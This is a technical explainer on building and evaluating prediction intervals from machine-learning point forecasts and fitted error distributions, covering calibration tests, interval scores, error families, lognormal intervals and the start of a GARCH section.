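# Prediction intervals from machine-learning point forecasts and fitted error distributions, and how well they are calibrated

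## Prediction intervals and how their calibration is measured

A prediction interval is a range of values that should contain a future outcome with a stated probability. For example, a grid operator might forecast with 90% probability that tomorrow's peak demand will be between 90 and 110 megawatts. Many machine-learning models output only a single number, with no indication of how far off it may be. One remedy is to fit a probability distribution to the model's past errors and use it to calculate a range. This hybrid interval takes its centre from machine learning and its width from classical statistics. The method works with any forecasting model because it needs only past forecasts and outcomes. Whether the intervals contain the outcome as often as stated has to be tested on data, and counting how many outcomes fall inside them is not enough.

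### From one number to a range

A point forecast ŷ is a single-number forecast of a future value y. The forecast error is e = y − ŷ, so it is positive when the forecast was too low. An error is held-out if y was not used in training the model, and in-sample if it was.

The nominal coverage of a prediction interval is the stated probability, say 90%, that the outcome will fall inside it. Empirical coverage is the share of outcomes that actually fall inside their intervals. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and sharpness is how narrow the intervals or distributions are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) say in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that a good forecaster makes forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

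The crudest prediction interval extends k standard deviations of past errors on either side of the point forecast ŷ, where k is a constant. With normally distributed errors, k = 1.5 gives an expected coverage of about 86%, according to the survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026). The method assumes that errors are independent and have constant spread. Real series often violate both assumptions, and the survey reports severe miscalibration as a result, especially for forecasts several steps ahead.

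### Three routes to an interval

A fully parametric model describes the whole process with a few equations. The usual example in finance is ARMA-GARCH. The ARMA part forecasts the next value as a weighted sum of recent values and recent errors, and the GARCH part makes the variance of the next error depend on recent squared errors and recent variances. The analyst also picks a distribution for the errors, estimates the parameters by maximum likelihood, and computes the interval from the fitted distribution. The interval is guaranteed to have the right coverage, apart from estimation error, only if the equations are right.

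Purely machine-learned and distribution-free methods drop the assumed distribution. Quantile regression trains a model to predict a chosen quantile of the outcome directly: a 5% quantile for the lower end of a 90% interval and a 95% quantile for the upper end. The training penalty is the pinball loss. For a predicted quantile q at level τ it is

τ (y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

At τ = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds q and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short. Raising q slightly therefore lowers the average loss until only 5% of outcomes lie above it, which is the definition of the 95% quantile. This holds for the training data, but coverage can drift from 95% on new data, and the method does not correct for that.

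Conformal prediction sets the interval's width from ranked held-out errors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the split version, in which the analyst trains the point forecaster on one part of the data, computes its absolute errors on another part, and sorts them. With 199 held-out errors and a 90% target, the half-width is the 180th smallest error. If the new error is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 200 errors is equally likely, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks and so has a 90% chance of ranking 180th or lower. This guarantee holds for any forecaster, error distribution and sample size. Conformalized quantile regression, a variant, starts from two predicted quantiles and moves both ends of the interval by the same amount, also chosen from ranked held-out results,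 so the width can still vary from case to case.

Time series are not exchangeable, because the order of the observations carries information. Stocker and colleagues simulated series of 900 points and split each equally into training, calibration and test periods. Split conformal intervals with a 90% target covered close to 90% of the test points when the process stayed the same. When the mean jumped at the start of the test period by one standard deviation of the noise, coverage fell to about 84%.

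The hybrid route keeps the learned point forecast and brings back the distribution. If F is the distribution fitted to the errors, the interval with nominal coverage 1 − α runs from ŷ plus the α/2 quantile of F to ŷ plus the 1 − α/2 quantile. (Some neural networks output the parameters of a distribution themselves, trained in one step. They count as machine-learned here, because nobody fits the error distribution separately.)

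Hybrid and conformal intervals can have the same centre and differ only in width. Popa, Basu and Wells (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing*, compared a Gaussian interval and a split conformal interval around the same forecast. With plenty of data and a small model, the Gaussian width depends on the root-mean-square error and the conformal width on a quantile of the absolute errors. The two widths agree only if the ratio of that quantile to the root-mean-square error is the same as for a normal distribution. For example, suppose the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, with a standard deviation of 1. The correct half-width at 90% is 1.63, and the normal formula gives almost the same value, 1.64. At 99% the correct half-width is 3.26, but the normal formula gives 2.58. An interval based on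 the wrong error distribution can therefore be well calibrated at one level and poorly calibrated at another.

Assuming a parametric error distribution makes it possible to compute high-coverage intervals from fewer held-out errors. A split conformal interval at 99% needs at least 99 held-out errors, and with fewer its width is infinite. A fitted distribution with two or three parameters can give a 99% interval from 50 errors, or a 99.9% interval from 500. How far such an interval can be trusted depends on the shape of the tail, and 50 errors provide very little information about that shape.

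### Right on average, wrong when it matters

If a 95% interval covers 99% of days in ten calm months and 75% of days in two turbulent ones, its average coverage over the year is exactly 95%, assuming months of equal length. The yearly figure alone would make the forecast look calibrated, even though the interval missed one day in four in the turbulent months, when a range was most useful.

Three notions of coverage help distinguish such cases. Average coverage, also called marginal or unconditional coverage, is measured over all the forecasts. Conditional coverage is the probability that an interval contains the outcome, given the information available when the forecaster issued it. Ideally it equals the nominal level for every forecast, but nobody can observe it directly because each day happens only once. The practical substitute is local coverage, the empirical coverage over a short period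 such as a month or a market crisis.

The conformal guarantee applies only to average coverage. Stocker and colleagues give the example of a forecaster calibrated in a quiet market and then used in a turbulent one. The point forecasts may stay unbiased, but the errors grow with the volatility and the fixed-width intervals become too narrow. In their own simulation, split conformal intervals achieved about 90% coverage on average for a series with changing variance. However, constant-width intervals on such a series must be too wide when the variance is low and too narrow when it is high.

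Econometricians have long known about the problem. In *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) complained that most of the literature assumed constant error variance even where the data clearly contradicted it, and then tested only average coverage.

Coverage also does not measure how useful an interval is. A forecaster who knows nothing can reach 95% coverage by giving an infinitely wide interval on a random 95% of days and an empty one on the rest. Comparing average widths helps, but an interval may be narrow because its coverage is too low, as Popa and colleagues point out. Even when two intervals have equal coverage, the narrower one is not always better.

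### Scores that combine calibration and sharpness

The interval score puts width and misses on a single scale. For an interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α it is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l,
IS = (u − l) if l ≤ y ≤ u,
IS = (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u.

A lower score is better. For a 90% interval from 90 to 110 megawatts, α = 0.1 and 2/α = 20. If demand is 104 megawatts, the interval contains it and the score is the interval's width, 20. If demand is 113 megawatts, the interval misses by 3, which adds a penalty of 20 × 3 to the width, and the score is 20 + 60 = 80.

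The factor 2/α gives forecasters the best average score when their intervals miss at the stated rate. For a 90% interval, widening by one megawatt at each end adds 2 to every score and takes 20 off the score of each outcome that still lies outside. These changes cancel on average when one outcome in ten lies outside, which is the stated miss rate. A forecaster who misses more often than that can improve the average score by widening the interval, and one who misses less often can do so by narrowing it.

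A score is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the distribution (or interval) they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, showed that the interval score is proper. To illustrate why it is needed, they simulated a series whose spread depends on its current value and produced 100,000 one-step 95% intervals with each of three methods.

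| 95% interval | Empirical coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True conditional distribution at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| One fixed range from the long-run distribution | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest average width with 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

Coverage does not distinguish the three intervals. The interval in the last row is the narrowest on average because it shrinks to a single point when the spread of the next value is largest. It misses these hardest cases and makes up the coverage by including more of the easy ones. The interval score ranks it behind the interval from the true distribution, because the score penalises misses by their size and misses in the volatile periods are large.

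Interval scores are comparable only at the same nominal level. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) gives the example of an outcome uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, for which the correct 90% interval has an expected score of 0.95 and the correct 80% interval has an expected score of 0.90. Both intervals are perfectly calibrated, so the 80% interval's lower score is due only to the choice of level.

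The pinball loss from quantile regression also serves as a score for a single quantile. Add the pinball losses of the two ends of an interval, multiply by 2/α, and the result is the interval score. For a whole predictive distribution with cumulative distribution function F, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where the integral runs over all x and 1{x ≥ y} is 1 for x at or above the outcome and 0 below it. The CRPS measures the squared gap between the forecast distribution and a step at the value that occurred. It also equals twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels from 0 to 1, an identity that *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) states in its appendix. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Gneiting and Raftery give a closed form. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and φ and Φ for the standard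 normal density and distribution function, it is

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ].

The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome and reduces to the absolute error for a point forecast, so point forecasts and full distributions can be compared on the same scale. The logarithmic score, which is the log of the forecast density at the outcome, becomes infinitely bad if the forecast rules out the outcome that occurs. The CRPS stays finite in that case, and *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that this may seem too lenient in some settings. This is a drawback for anyone who cares about the 1% tail, because a hybrid with a good centre and a poor tail can still get a good CRPS.

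According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Gneiting and Raftery define all these scores so that higher is better, while most later work defines them as penalties, where lower is better. Readers who go back to the original papers should therefore check the sign.

### The probability integral transform

A histogram of the probability integral transform (PIT) often shows what is wrong with forecasts, whereas scores only rank them. The PIT value for each forecast is F(y), the probability that the forecast distribution gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If the distributions are right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the histogram is flat.

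Gneiting and colleagues describe what common departures from a flat histogram indicate. A U shape means that too many outcomes fell in the tails, usually because the predictive distributions are too narrow. A hump in the middle means the distributions are too wide, and a triangular shape suggests bias. Ten or twenty bins are generally enough. With twenty bins, the share of outcomes in the middle eighteen is the empirical coverage of the central 90% interval.

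A perfect forecast has a flat histogram, but so do some imperfect ones. In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, each day had its own randomly drawn mean, and the outcome scattered around that mean with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew the day's mean and gave the exact distribution. Another ignored the day and always gave the long-run distribution. Both produced flat histograms over 10,000 days. The first forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes, with an average width of 3.29 and a CRPS of 0.56. The second's covered 90.7%, with an average width of 4.65 and a CRPS of 0.78. Two other forecasters with deliberate errors also produced flat histograms, and their widths and scores fell between those of the first two.

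### Sampling error and formal tests

Empirical coverage is a rough estimate on samples of ordinary size. If a 95% interval's true coverage is exactly 95% and the trials are independent, the standard error of its empirical coverage over n forecasts is √(0.95 × 0.05 / n). For n = 500 that is 0.0097, or about 1 percentage point. A method with exact coverage will therefore usually show between 93% and 97%, so coverage of 94.6% for one method and 95.3% for another is no reason to prefer either. Local coverage is estimated much less precisely, with a standard error of nearly 5 points over a month of 21 trading days. Clustered misses usually increase the standard error, because 500 dependent trials then carry less information than 500 independent ones.

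The Kupiec test, which dates from 1995, turns this into a formal check of whether the miss rate is right. With m misses in n forecasts and a stated miss rate p, it compares the likelihood of the data at p with the likelihood at the observed rate m/n, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out. The statistic is

LR = 2 [ m ln(m/(np)) + (n − m) ln((n − m)/(n(1 − p))) ].

If the true miss rate is p, LR approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so the test rejects that rate at the 5% level when LR exceeds 3.84. For 500 forecasts at 95% coverage, we expect 25 misses. The interval still passes with 35 misses (LR = 3.77), even though it covered only 93%, and fails with 36 (LR = 4.51).

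The order of the misses makes no difference to the Kupiec test. The Christoffersen test adds a check for clustering. It counts how often a miss followed a hit (n₀₁) and how often a miss followed a miss (n₁₁), along with the corresponding hits (n₀₀ and n₁₀). From these counts come two miss rates:

π₀ = n₀₁/(n₀₀ + n₀₁) after a hit, and π₁ = n₁₁/(n₁₀ + n₁₁) after a miss.

If misses are independent, the two rates should be equal apart from noise. A second likelihood ratio compares a model with separate rates to one with a common rate. Adding it to the Kupiec statistic gives a joint test with two degrees of freedom and a 5% threshold of 5.99. *The Uncertain Shape of Grey Swans* (2020) gives the full formula.

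A 95% interval that misses exactly 25 of 500 outcomes has a Kupiec statistic of zero. If ten of those misses come directly after another miss, and the series begins and ends with a hit, the miss rate is 3.2% after a hit and 40% after a miss. The clustering statistic is then about 32, so the interval fails by a wide margin even though its average coverage is exactly right.

Clustered misses show that the width of the intervals did not follow the volatility. Correcting for this can go too far. *Volatility in Prediction Markets* (2026) found clustered misses in 95% intervals from a structural model of hourly prediction-market prices. There were 0.0042 more back-to-back misses per pair of consecutive hours than expected if misses fell at random. After a multiplier widened the intervals following large price moves, there were 0.0040 fewer than expected.

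Both tests can fail to detect poor calibration. The Christoffersen test checks only for dependence between consecutive days, so it has little power against misses that cluster within a week without falling on adjacent days, a limitation that *Real-time VaR Calculations for Crypto Derivatives in kdb+/q* (2023) mentions. Short samples are a bigger problem. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, simulated 250-day histories of returns with GARCH variance and tested forecasts of the 1% value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred. One model assumed a normal distribution with constant variance, set to the correct long-run value. It therefore ignored changes in volatility, the fault that the Christoffersen test is designed to detect. The Kupiec test rejected this model in 21% of the histories and the joint test in 25%. For a model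 whose constant variance was also too low, the rejection rates were still only 52% and 56%. At the 1% level, a year of daily data is expected to contain only two or three misses, so a pass is weak evidence that an interval is calibrated.

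## Building an interval from a point forecast and a fitted error distribution

The simplest hybrid interval assumes that the errors have the same spread and shape at every date in the record. GARCH models let the spread change over time, but the other steps stay the same.

### The steps

1. Train the forecaster on a window of past data.
2. Forecast outcomes that come after that window and record each held-out error, eᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ. Moving the training window forward between forecasts gives a longer record.
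3. Estimate the bias as the mean error ē.
4. Estimate the scale as the standard deviation σ̂ of the errors around ē.
5. Fit a shape, such as a Student t distribution, to the standardised errors (eᵢ − ē)/σ̂, and compute its quantiles q(p).
6. For a new forecast ŷ, report the interval from ŷ + ē + σ̂ q(α/2) to ŷ + ē + σ̂ q(1 − α/2), which has nominal coverage 1 − α.
7. Move both the training data and the error record forward as outcomes arrive, and repeat.

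Suppose the forecast for tomorrow's peak demand is 100 megawatts, and past errors had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 6. If the errors are normally distributed, q(0.95) = 1.645, so the 90% interval is 102 ± 9.9, or about 92 to 112 megawatts.

Skipping the bias correction lowers coverage. If the bias is half a standard deviation and the errors are normal, a nominal 95% interval centred on the raw forecast covers about 92% of outcomes. Using the root-mean-square error, which includes the bias, as the scale brings coverage back to about 95%, but the interval is then 12% wider than necessary and nearly all the outcomes it misses fall on one side.

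In *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, Lee and Scholtes (2013) proved that, when this procedure uses a normal error distribution, average coverage approaches the nominal level as more errors are recorded, even if the forecaster is biased or misspecified. The proof requires a series whose statistical behaviour does not change over time, normally distributed errors, and a training window of fixed length. An expanding window would mix errors from an early forecaster trained on little data with those from a later, better one. In their simulations and exchange-rate data, the intervals were fairly robust up to ten steps ahead once the sample exceeded 120 observations.

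Uniejewski (2024), in *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging*, applied the procedure to hourly electricity prices in Germany and Spain. The point forecast was an average of five linear autregressions, each trained on the previous 728 days. For each hour of the day, Uniejewski fitted a Johnson's SU distribution (described below) to the last 182 days of errors and added 99 percentiles of that distribution to the point forecast. Both windows moved forward one day at a time. Serafin and Uniejewski (2024), in *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*, kept the 182 days of errors but shortened the training window to 364 days. With a 182-day error window, errors from a price crisis drop out after half a year. A longer window would give steadier estimates but would keep those errors for longer.

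Forecasts several steps ahead need a separate error distribution for each horizon, because errors usually grow with the horizon. The direct solution is to repeat steps 2 to 5 for each horizon. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) takes this approach for economic data. It keeps each horizon's distribution constant over time because there were too few past errors to estimate anything more elaborate.

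### Why the errors must be held out

In-sample errors are usually smaller than held-out errors, because training adjusts the model to reduce them. If they are 20% smaller, a nominal 95% normal interval fitted to them extends only 0.8 × 1.96 = 1.57 true standard deviations either side of the forecast and covers about 88% of outcomes. A nominal 99% interval covers about 96%, so it misses at about four times the stated rate.

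Even a modest amount of fitting can make a model's in-sample errors noticeably smaller than its errors on new outcomes. In ordinary linear regression with p coefficients and n observations, the in-sample errors have an average variance of σ²(1 − p/n), where σ² is the noise variance. Errors on new outcomes at the same inputs have an average variance of σ²(1 + p/n). With 22 coefficients and 100 observations, the in-sample errors are therefore about 20% smaller in standard deviation than the errors on new outcomes.

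In *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) trained linear regressions on 100 points with between 5 and 200 inputs, and built nominal 90% intervals from the in-sample errors. Coverage fell as the number of inputs grew. With 100 or more inputs, the regression fitted the training data perfectly, so the in-sample errors were zero and the intervals had zero width and zero coverage. Large neural networks and boosted trees can also fit their training data almost exactly.

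In-sample errors can be much smaller than errors on new data. Kim, Dean and Soma (2026), in *Mind the Residual Gap*, trained a model to predict detailed wind fields from coarse ones. Its mean squared error was 0.55 in-sample and 4.29 on new data, so its root-mean-square error was 64% smaller in-sample. If the standard deviation of a single normally distributed error were understated by that proportion, a nominal 95% interval would cover only about 52% of outcomes.

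Overfitting is one reason out-of-sample errors tend to have a larger variance. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, adds that the analyst may have chosen the wrong model, or the process may have changed since the model was fitted. Held-out errors include the effects of a wrong model and of changes that have already happened, but not of changes after the last recorded error.

Holding data out usually makes a forecaster less accurate, because it has less data to train on. Cross-validation reduces this loss. The analyst splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains ten models that each leave out one part, and collects each model's errors on the part it left out. Every observation then supplies one held-out error. This is risky for time series, because most of the models have trained on data from after the outcomes they predict. Rolling forecasts avoid this problem but require training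 the model many times. Errors on data used for tuning, for example to decide when to stop training a network, are also partly in-sample.

*Getting more from your regression model* (2022) allows the spread to be estimated from training errors unless they differ much from validation errors. Its experiments excluded models whose training error was less than half their validation error. That limit is loose, given how much a 20% gap reduces coverage. For random forests, the paper recommends using out-of-bag errors instead, which come from predicting each observation with only the trees that did not train on it.

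In one large study, however, in-sample errors mostly did better than held-out errors. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 14,407 monthly series, using three classical forecasters (Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA) and four ways of turning errors into a distribution. In-sample errors gave the better CRPS in 11 of the 12 combinations. In those 11, their improvement over the forecasters' standard normal distributions was 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points larger than that of held-out errors. In-sample errors were also much faster to compute. ARIMA took about 1 second per series, compared with more than 3 minutes for the rolling forecasts that held-out errors require.

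This result does not carry over to most machine-learning models. Zaborowski and colleagues used the in-sample errors mainly for their shape. They rescaled the resulting distributions with each forecaster's formula for its forecast standard deviation, which corrects for the number of fitted parameters. A neural network has no comparable formula. The in-sample record also contained 72 more errors per series, which may explain some of its advantage. For simple models, the study supports taking the shape of the error distribution from in-sample errors and its scale from a more reliable source.

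### Four error distributions

Let m be the centre of the error distribution and σ its standard deviation. The normal density is

f(e) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(e − m)²/(2σ²)).

It has no further parameters, so choosing it fixes the shape in advance.

The standardised Student t distribution adds one parameter, the degrees of freedom ν, which must exceed 2 for the variance to exist:

f(e) = Γ((ν+1)/2) / (Γ(ν/2) σ√(π(ν−2))) · [1 + (e − m)²/((ν−2)σ²)]^(−(ν+1)/2),

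where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. "Standardised" means that σ is the actual standard deviation. An ordinary t variable has variance ν/(ν−2), so its quantiles need multiplying by √((ν−2)/ν) before they can serve as q(p) in step 6. Forgetting this factor when ν = 5 makes every interval 29% too wide. Small values of ν give heavy tails, and as ν grows the distribution approaches the normal.

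The generalised error distribution has a shape parameter β and a scale parameter s:

f(e) = β/(2sΓ(1/β)) · exp(−(|e − m|/s)^β), with σ² = s²Γ(3/β)/Γ(1/β).

The generalized normal distribution with shape parameter β is the normal distribution at β = 2 and the Laplace distribution at β = 1. Values below 2 give a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, and values above 2 give lighter tails.

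The two heavy-tailed families differ most in their extreme tails. At the 99% level, a Laplace interval extends 3.26 standard deviations on either side, and a t interval with 5 degrees of freedom extends 3.12. But the probability of an error larger than ten standard deviations is about 1 in 1.4 million under the Laplace distribution and 1 in 20,000 under the t. Data from the middle of the distribution may not be enough to tell the two families apart.

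All three families are symmetric. Johnson's SU distribution can also be skewed, which makes it useful for errors that are larger in one direction. It comes from stretching a standard normal variable Z:

e = ξ + λ sinh((Z − γ)/δ), with λ > 0 and δ > 0.

Writing u = (e − ξ)/λ, the density is

f(e) = δ/(λ√(2π)) · 1/√(1 + u²) · exp(−½[γ + δ asinh(u)]²).

Here ξ sets the location and λ the scale. A negative γ gives a longer right tail, and a smaller δ gives heavier tails. The quantile at level p is ξ + λ sinh((z(p) − γ)/δ), where z(p) is the standard normal quantile. For example, with a price forecast of 50 euros and ξ = 0, λ = 10, γ = −0.5 and δ = 1.5, the 5% and 95% error quantiles are −8.4 and 19.7, so the 90% interval runs from 41.6 to 69.7 euros. The location and skewness parameters already account for any bias, so adding ē would correct for it twice. Later tests on electricity prices compare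 this distribution with simpler ones.

For all four families, maximum likelihood chooses the parameter values that make the recorded errors most probable, which are those that maximise the sum of ln f(eᵢ). For the normal distribution, this gives the mean error and the root-mean-square deviation from it, and for the Laplace, the median error and the mean absolute deviation from that median. The t, the general form of the generalised error distribution and Johnson's SU need a numerical search, which usually estimates centre, scale and shape together, so it replaces steps 3 to 5.

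The choice of family changes how much influence a large error has. With ν fixed, the maximum-likelihood scale of the t distribution satisfies

σ² = (1/n) Σ wᵢ(eᵢ − m)², where wᵢ = (ν+1)/(ν − 2 + (eᵢ − m)²/σ²).

When the fitted distribution is normal, every error has a weight of 1. With a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, an error of four standard deviations gets about one sixth of the weight of an error near zero, so a single extreme day widens a t interval much less than a normal one.

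Chatfield recommends checking the errors for asymmetry and heavy tails before using normal quantiles. A histogram of PIT values can reveal both, preferably when made from errors not used to fit the distribution. The histogram is a weak check on the far tail, because fewer than two of 182 errors are expected to fall outside a correct 99% interval.

### What the wrong shape does to coverage

Suppose the true errors follow a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, and the analyst fits a normal distribution with exactly the right variance, 5/3. The standard deviation is 1.291, so the normal 80% interval extends 1.282 × 1.291 = 1.65 either side of the centre. The true errors fall within that interval with probability 84%. The same calculation at other levels gives the following:

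| Nominal coverage | Correct half-width (standard deviations) | Normal half-width (standard deviations) | Actual coverage of the normal interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 57.6% |
| 80% | 1.14 | 1.28 | 84.1% |
| 90% | 1.56 | 1.64 | 91.3% |
| 95% | 1.99 | 1.96 | 94.7% |
| 99% | 3.12 | 2.58 | 97.9% |
| 99.9% | 5.32 | 3.29 | 99.2% |

The normal intervals are too wide at moderate coverage levels and too narrow at high ones. At equal variance, a distribution with more probability in the far tails must also have more near the centre. Switching from a normal to a heavy-tailed fit therefore narrows the 80% interval and widens the 99% interval, in this case by 11% and 21% respectively.

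A test at the 95% level alone would almost certainly miss the error, because detecting a shortfall of a quarter of a percentage point takes tens of thousands of forecasts, according to the standard-error formula for coverage. Outcomes fall outside the 99% interval twice as often as stated, and outside the 99.9% interval eight times as often. The wrong distribution shape is therefore often tolerable for someone who needs 80% or 95% intervals, but not for a bank that sets aside capital against a one-in-a-thousand loss.

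This example assumes that the analyst knows the variance, which isolates the effect of the distribution's shape. Heavy tails also make the variance harder to estimate. With 100 errors, the standard error of σ̂ is about 7% of its value if the errors are normal, but about 14% if they follow this t distribution.

### Lognormal intervals for positive quantities

For sales, demand or case counts, errors often grow in proportion to the level, so an additive error with constant spread fits poorly. It can also produce impossible limits. A normal interval around a forecast of 100 with a standard deviation of 66 has a lower 95% limit of −29. The remedy is to model the ratio of outcome to forecast. Define the log error as

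u = ln y − ln ŷ,

and assume that it is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, the log-scale. It then lies between μ + z(α/2)s and μ + z(1 − α/2)s with probability 1 − α. Since y = ŷ exp(u) and the exponential function is increasing, the outcome lies with the same probability between

ŷ exp(μ + z(α/2)s) and ŷ exp(μ + z(1 − α/2)s).

This is the lognormal interval. Its limits are always positive, the upper side is longer, and the width is proportional to the forecast.

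The value of μ depends on whether the point forecast is a median or a mean. Half of all log errors lie below μ, so the median outcome is ŷ exp(μ). The mean is higher, ŷ exp(μ + s²/2), because the distribution has a long right tail. So μ is 0 if the forecast is a median and −s²/2 if it is a mean.

For a forecast of 100 and lognormal errors with a log-scale standard deviation of 0.3, treating the forecast as the median gives a 95% interval of 100 × exp(±0.588), or about 56 to 180. If the forecast is treated as the mean instead, the median is 100 × exp(−0.045) = 95.6, and the interval is about 53 to 172.

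Which version is right depends on the training loss. A model trained to minimise squared error on the original scale estimates the mean, and one trained on absolute error estimates the median. Another common choice is to train with squared error on ln y, so that the model predicts the mean of ln y. If the log errors are normal, this is also the median of ln y, and its exponential is the median of y. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* states that back-transformed predictions in the company's forecasting software are medians and that the interval limits undergo the same inverse transformation. R-bloggers' *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (2014) adds that the transformation preserves coverage but that medians, unlike means, do not add up. For example, the sum of the median forecasts for ten shops is not the median forecast for their total.

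Confusing the two versions barely reduces total coverage when the log-scale is small. If the forecast of 100 is a mean but the analyst reports 56 to 180, coverage is still 94.7%, though 3.5% of outcomes fall below the interval and 1.7% above it, instead of 2.5% each. At a log-scale of 1, coverage falls to 92%, and the upper limit is 710 instead of 431.

Estimating μ from held-out log errors avoids having to choose its value based on the training loss, and it also corrects other biases. But it needs enough data. At a log-scale of 0.3, 50 errors give a standard error of 0.042, almost as large as the correction of 0.045. With so few errors, knowing the training loss is more useful than the estimate.

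### Zeros and negative values

The lognormal distribution gives no probability to zero or negative outcomes. A single zero in the record makes ln y undefined, so the fit fails. If zeros are rare, a common fix is to use ln(1 + y). Barber and colleagues did this for the number of comments on blog posts and for a score of medical visits, both very skewed. Each limit of the interval is then (1 + ŷ)exp(μ + z(p)s) − 1. With ŷ = 2, μ = 0 and s = 0.8, the 95% limits are −0.4 and 13.4. The analyst can raise the lower limit to zero without changing coverage, since no outcome is negative. The added 1 is arbitrary, though, so the interval depends on whether the analyst counts sales in single units or in thousands.

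If zeros are common, a continuous distribution is inadequate because it assigns zero probability to any exact value. The usual solution combines a probability that the outcome is zero with a lognormal distribution for the positive outcomes.

Electricity prices can be negative, so adding 1 does not help. Among other transformations, Uniejewski used the inverse hyperbolic sine, asinh(x) = ln(x + √(x² + 1)), after subtracting the median price and dividing by the mean absolute deviation. It is close to ln(2x) for large positive x, close to −ln(2|x|) for large negative x, and almost a straight line near zero. If the errors are normal on this scale, the price follows a Johnson's SU distribution whose spread and skewness change with the forecast. This is more flexible than fitting one such distribution to all the errors on the price scale, as in the steps above, but it relies on the transformation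 being right at every price level.

### A fitted distribution or the errors themselves

Steps 4 and 5 are optional. The analyst can instead add the quantiles of the recorded errors directly to the forecast, a method known in finance as historical simulation. With 1,000 errors, the 90% interval runs roughly from the forecast plus the 50th smallest error to the forecast plus the 50th largest. The analyst doesn't have to assume a shape for the error distribution or treat skewness separately. Lee and Scholtes proved that these intervals also reach the right average coverage in large samples, under conditions that do not include normality.

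As with conformal prediction, an interval bounded by observed errors cannot reach high coverage when there are few of them. The full range of 20 independent errors contains the next one with a probability of only 19/21, or 90.5%. A normal distribution fitted to the same 20 errors gives a nominal 95% interval that covers about 93% if the errors are normal. Replacing 1.96 with a slightly larger multiplier from the t distribution, which accounts for the estimated mean and variance, corrects this undercoverage.

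A correct parametric form also gives limits that vary less from sample to sample, because every error helps to estimate the scale, whereas an extreme quantile estimated from ranked errors depends on only a few of them. For normal errors in large samples, the ranked errors must number about 2.4 times as many to estimate the 97.5% quantile as precisely as a fitted normal does, and about 5.5 times as many for the 99.5% quantile. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) shows more generally that the parameter estimates reach the best precision theory allows in large samples if the assumed family is right, but that the intervals lose their calibration guarantee if it is wrong.

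The gain in precision from fitting a distribution can disappear when the errors don't follow that distribution. Suppose a 95% interval is built from 100 errors whose centre is known to be zero. If it is based on ranked absolute errors, its true coverage varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, whatever the error distribution. With a normal fit, the standard deviation is about 1.6 points for normal errors but about 2.3 for t errors with 5 degrees of freedom, because a few large errors then dominate the estimated variance.

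Split conformal prediction ranks absolute errors, so it treats positive and negative errors alike and uses both to estimate one quantile. According to *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024), combining them this way can help in small samples but is suboptimal in large ones if the true errors are skewed or biased.

The choice of method makes little difference when there are many errors to estimate from and the nominal level is moderate. Randahl, Hjort and Williams (2026), in *pintervals*, predicted voter turnout in US counties with a random forest and used half of the counties to estimate the error distribution. On the other half, nominal 90% intervals covered 90.9% with conformal prediction, 91.1% with a normal distribution, 90.8% with a logistic distribution and 90.7% with resampled errors. Over repeated random splits, the parametric intervals covered slightly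 too much on average and the resampled ones slightly too little. A normal distribution fitted to heavy-tailed errors would produce excess coverage at 90%, but its 99% intervals would cover too little.

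## Letting the error spread change over time with GARCH

When volatility changes, a constant error scale makes intervals too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones. Suppose a forecaster's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 half the time and 1.32 the other half. Their overall variance is almost exactly 1, so a constant nominal 95% interval extends 1.96 either side of the forecast. It covers nearly every outcome in the calm half but only about 86% in the turbulent half, or about 93% overall.

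Fitting a heavier-tailed distribution can correct average coverage but not the imbalance between calm and turbulent periods. An interval that extends 2.17 either side of the forecast covers 95% of outcomes on average, but one outcome in ten still falls outside it in the turbulent half and almost none in the calm half. An interval that extends 0.98 either side in the calm half and 2.59 in the turbulent half covers 95% in both. It is also 18% narrower on average and has an expected interval score of 4.26 instead of 5.45.

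To build such an interval, the analyst needs a forecast of the error's standard deviation. Past errors help predict it because errors tend to be similar in size to the ones just before them.

### From ARCH to GARCH

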